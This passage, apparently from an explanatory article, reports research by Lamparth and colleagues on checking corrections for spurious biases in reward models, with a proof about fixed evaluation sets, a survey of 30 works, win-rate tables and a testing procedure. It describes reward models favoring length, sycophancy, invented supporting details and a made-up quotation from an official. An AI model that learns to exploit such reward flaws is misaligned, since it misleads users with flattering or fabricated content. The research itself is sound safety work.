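| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

This is the core of the proof by Lamparth and colleagues (0.2 stands in for any small positive number). Every score the developers could calculate from the fixed set is the same for all four, because the answers and their rewards are the same. Knowing the true quality of every answer in the set wouldn't help, because the outcome depends on the chat model's own answers, which the set doesn't contain.

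Confidence falls in the third row, so this is substitution only in the broad sense. If the first correlation were −0.5, confidence would rise and the proof would still work.

The proof shows that a fixed set can mislead, not that it usually does. Lamparth and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that the different outcomes "produce identical observables", but later changed this to the more accurate "can produce". Scores on fixed sets are still somewhat informative. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well they worked for best-of-N and 0.61 with how well they worked for reinforcement learning.

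The proof also has an exception. If the fixed set consists of the starting model's own answers, a developer can weight each one by e^(reward/β) to estimate what the trained model will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers the starting model rarely gives, because the set will contain few of them.

The outcomes are classified only by changes in average quality and in the spurious features, so a developer can tell them apart by measuring both in the trained models' answers. The hard part is knowing the answers' true quality and deciding which features are spurious.

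### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training. None reported enough evidence to establish success by their definition.

| Evidence about the answers after correction | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the work didn't report the necessary changes in other features | 12 |
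| No measurement of the change in quality | 13 |

None of the 30 works measured the confidence expressed in a model's answers after the correction. This gap matters because removing a reward for length could easily affect how much the model hedges.

But the survey doesn't show that the corrections failed. Lamparth and colleagues invented the standard, and many of the works predate it. Any of the 12 works in the second row could have succeeded without proving that it did. The standard is also strict. A developer might accept a correction that made answers much more accurate and slightly more cheerful, but that correction wouldn't count as a full success if cheerfulness was on the list of spurious features.

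The five works in the first row include the length calibration by Huang and colleagues and the null-space projection by Fein, Lamparth and others. Lamparth and colleagues put both in that row because, in the best-of-64 comparison, each correction led at least one reward model to choose worse answers. The results for length calibration on AlpacaEval varied between reward models. A win rate above 50% means that the judge preferred the answers chosen after the correction.

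| Reward model | Length correlation before | Length correlation after | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

In correlations across answers to the same prompt, all three Skywork models went from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones. The judge preferred the new choices of two reward models and the old choices of two others, and had no clear preference for Skywork Llama. The accuracy of Ai2's choices on the mathematics questions also fell, from 71.5% to 67.9%.

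These results support the warning about fixed sets, because the calibration had nearly removed the correlation across all the answers combined. But they don't show that one style bias replaced another, because length was the only style feature the researchers measured. The differences in win rate are small. The smallest Skywork model developed the strongest bias against longer answers but had the largest gain in win rate, so a new length bias doesn't necessarily mean worse answers.

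### How to check a correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on the answers that a model gives after training, or on the answers that best-of-N selects. Best-of-N is cheaper, but it only roughly predicts what reinforcement learning would do. In outline, the procedure is:

1. List the spurious features to track. The list should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and preferably also hedging and formatting.
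2. Optimize the same starting model with the original reward and with the corrected one.
3. Compare the two sets of answers on quality and on every feature in the list. The judge of quality shouldn't use the same criteria as the reward.
4. Report how widely the reward scores are spread before and after the correction. If a correction halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but training behaves as if β had doubled.
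5. Repeat the test with a starting model from a different family, and with a correction estimated on a different fixed set, for example one with human labels instead of machine labels.
6. If quality falls, try smaller corrections to see whether the original one was simply too large.

Lamparth and colleagues tracked the three basic features in their length-penalty experiment but used only one starting model. A single case can show that substitution is possible, but not how often it happens.

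Developers also have to decide how large a change must be before it counts. By default, Lamparth and colleagues count any statistically significant change, without adjusting for the number of features. If a developer tracks ten independent features at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to change even if none did. The researchers would rather accept these false alarms than miss a real substitution.

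A correction that passes its checks could still have changed a feature nobody tracked. Tracking only length, confidence and sycophancy would have missed ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. Automated searches can suggest features to add to the list. Lamparth and colleagues cite a search that tested 17 candidate features on the Skywork reward model, which they used in their training experiment. The reward model favored 10 that a judge model disfavored, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official.
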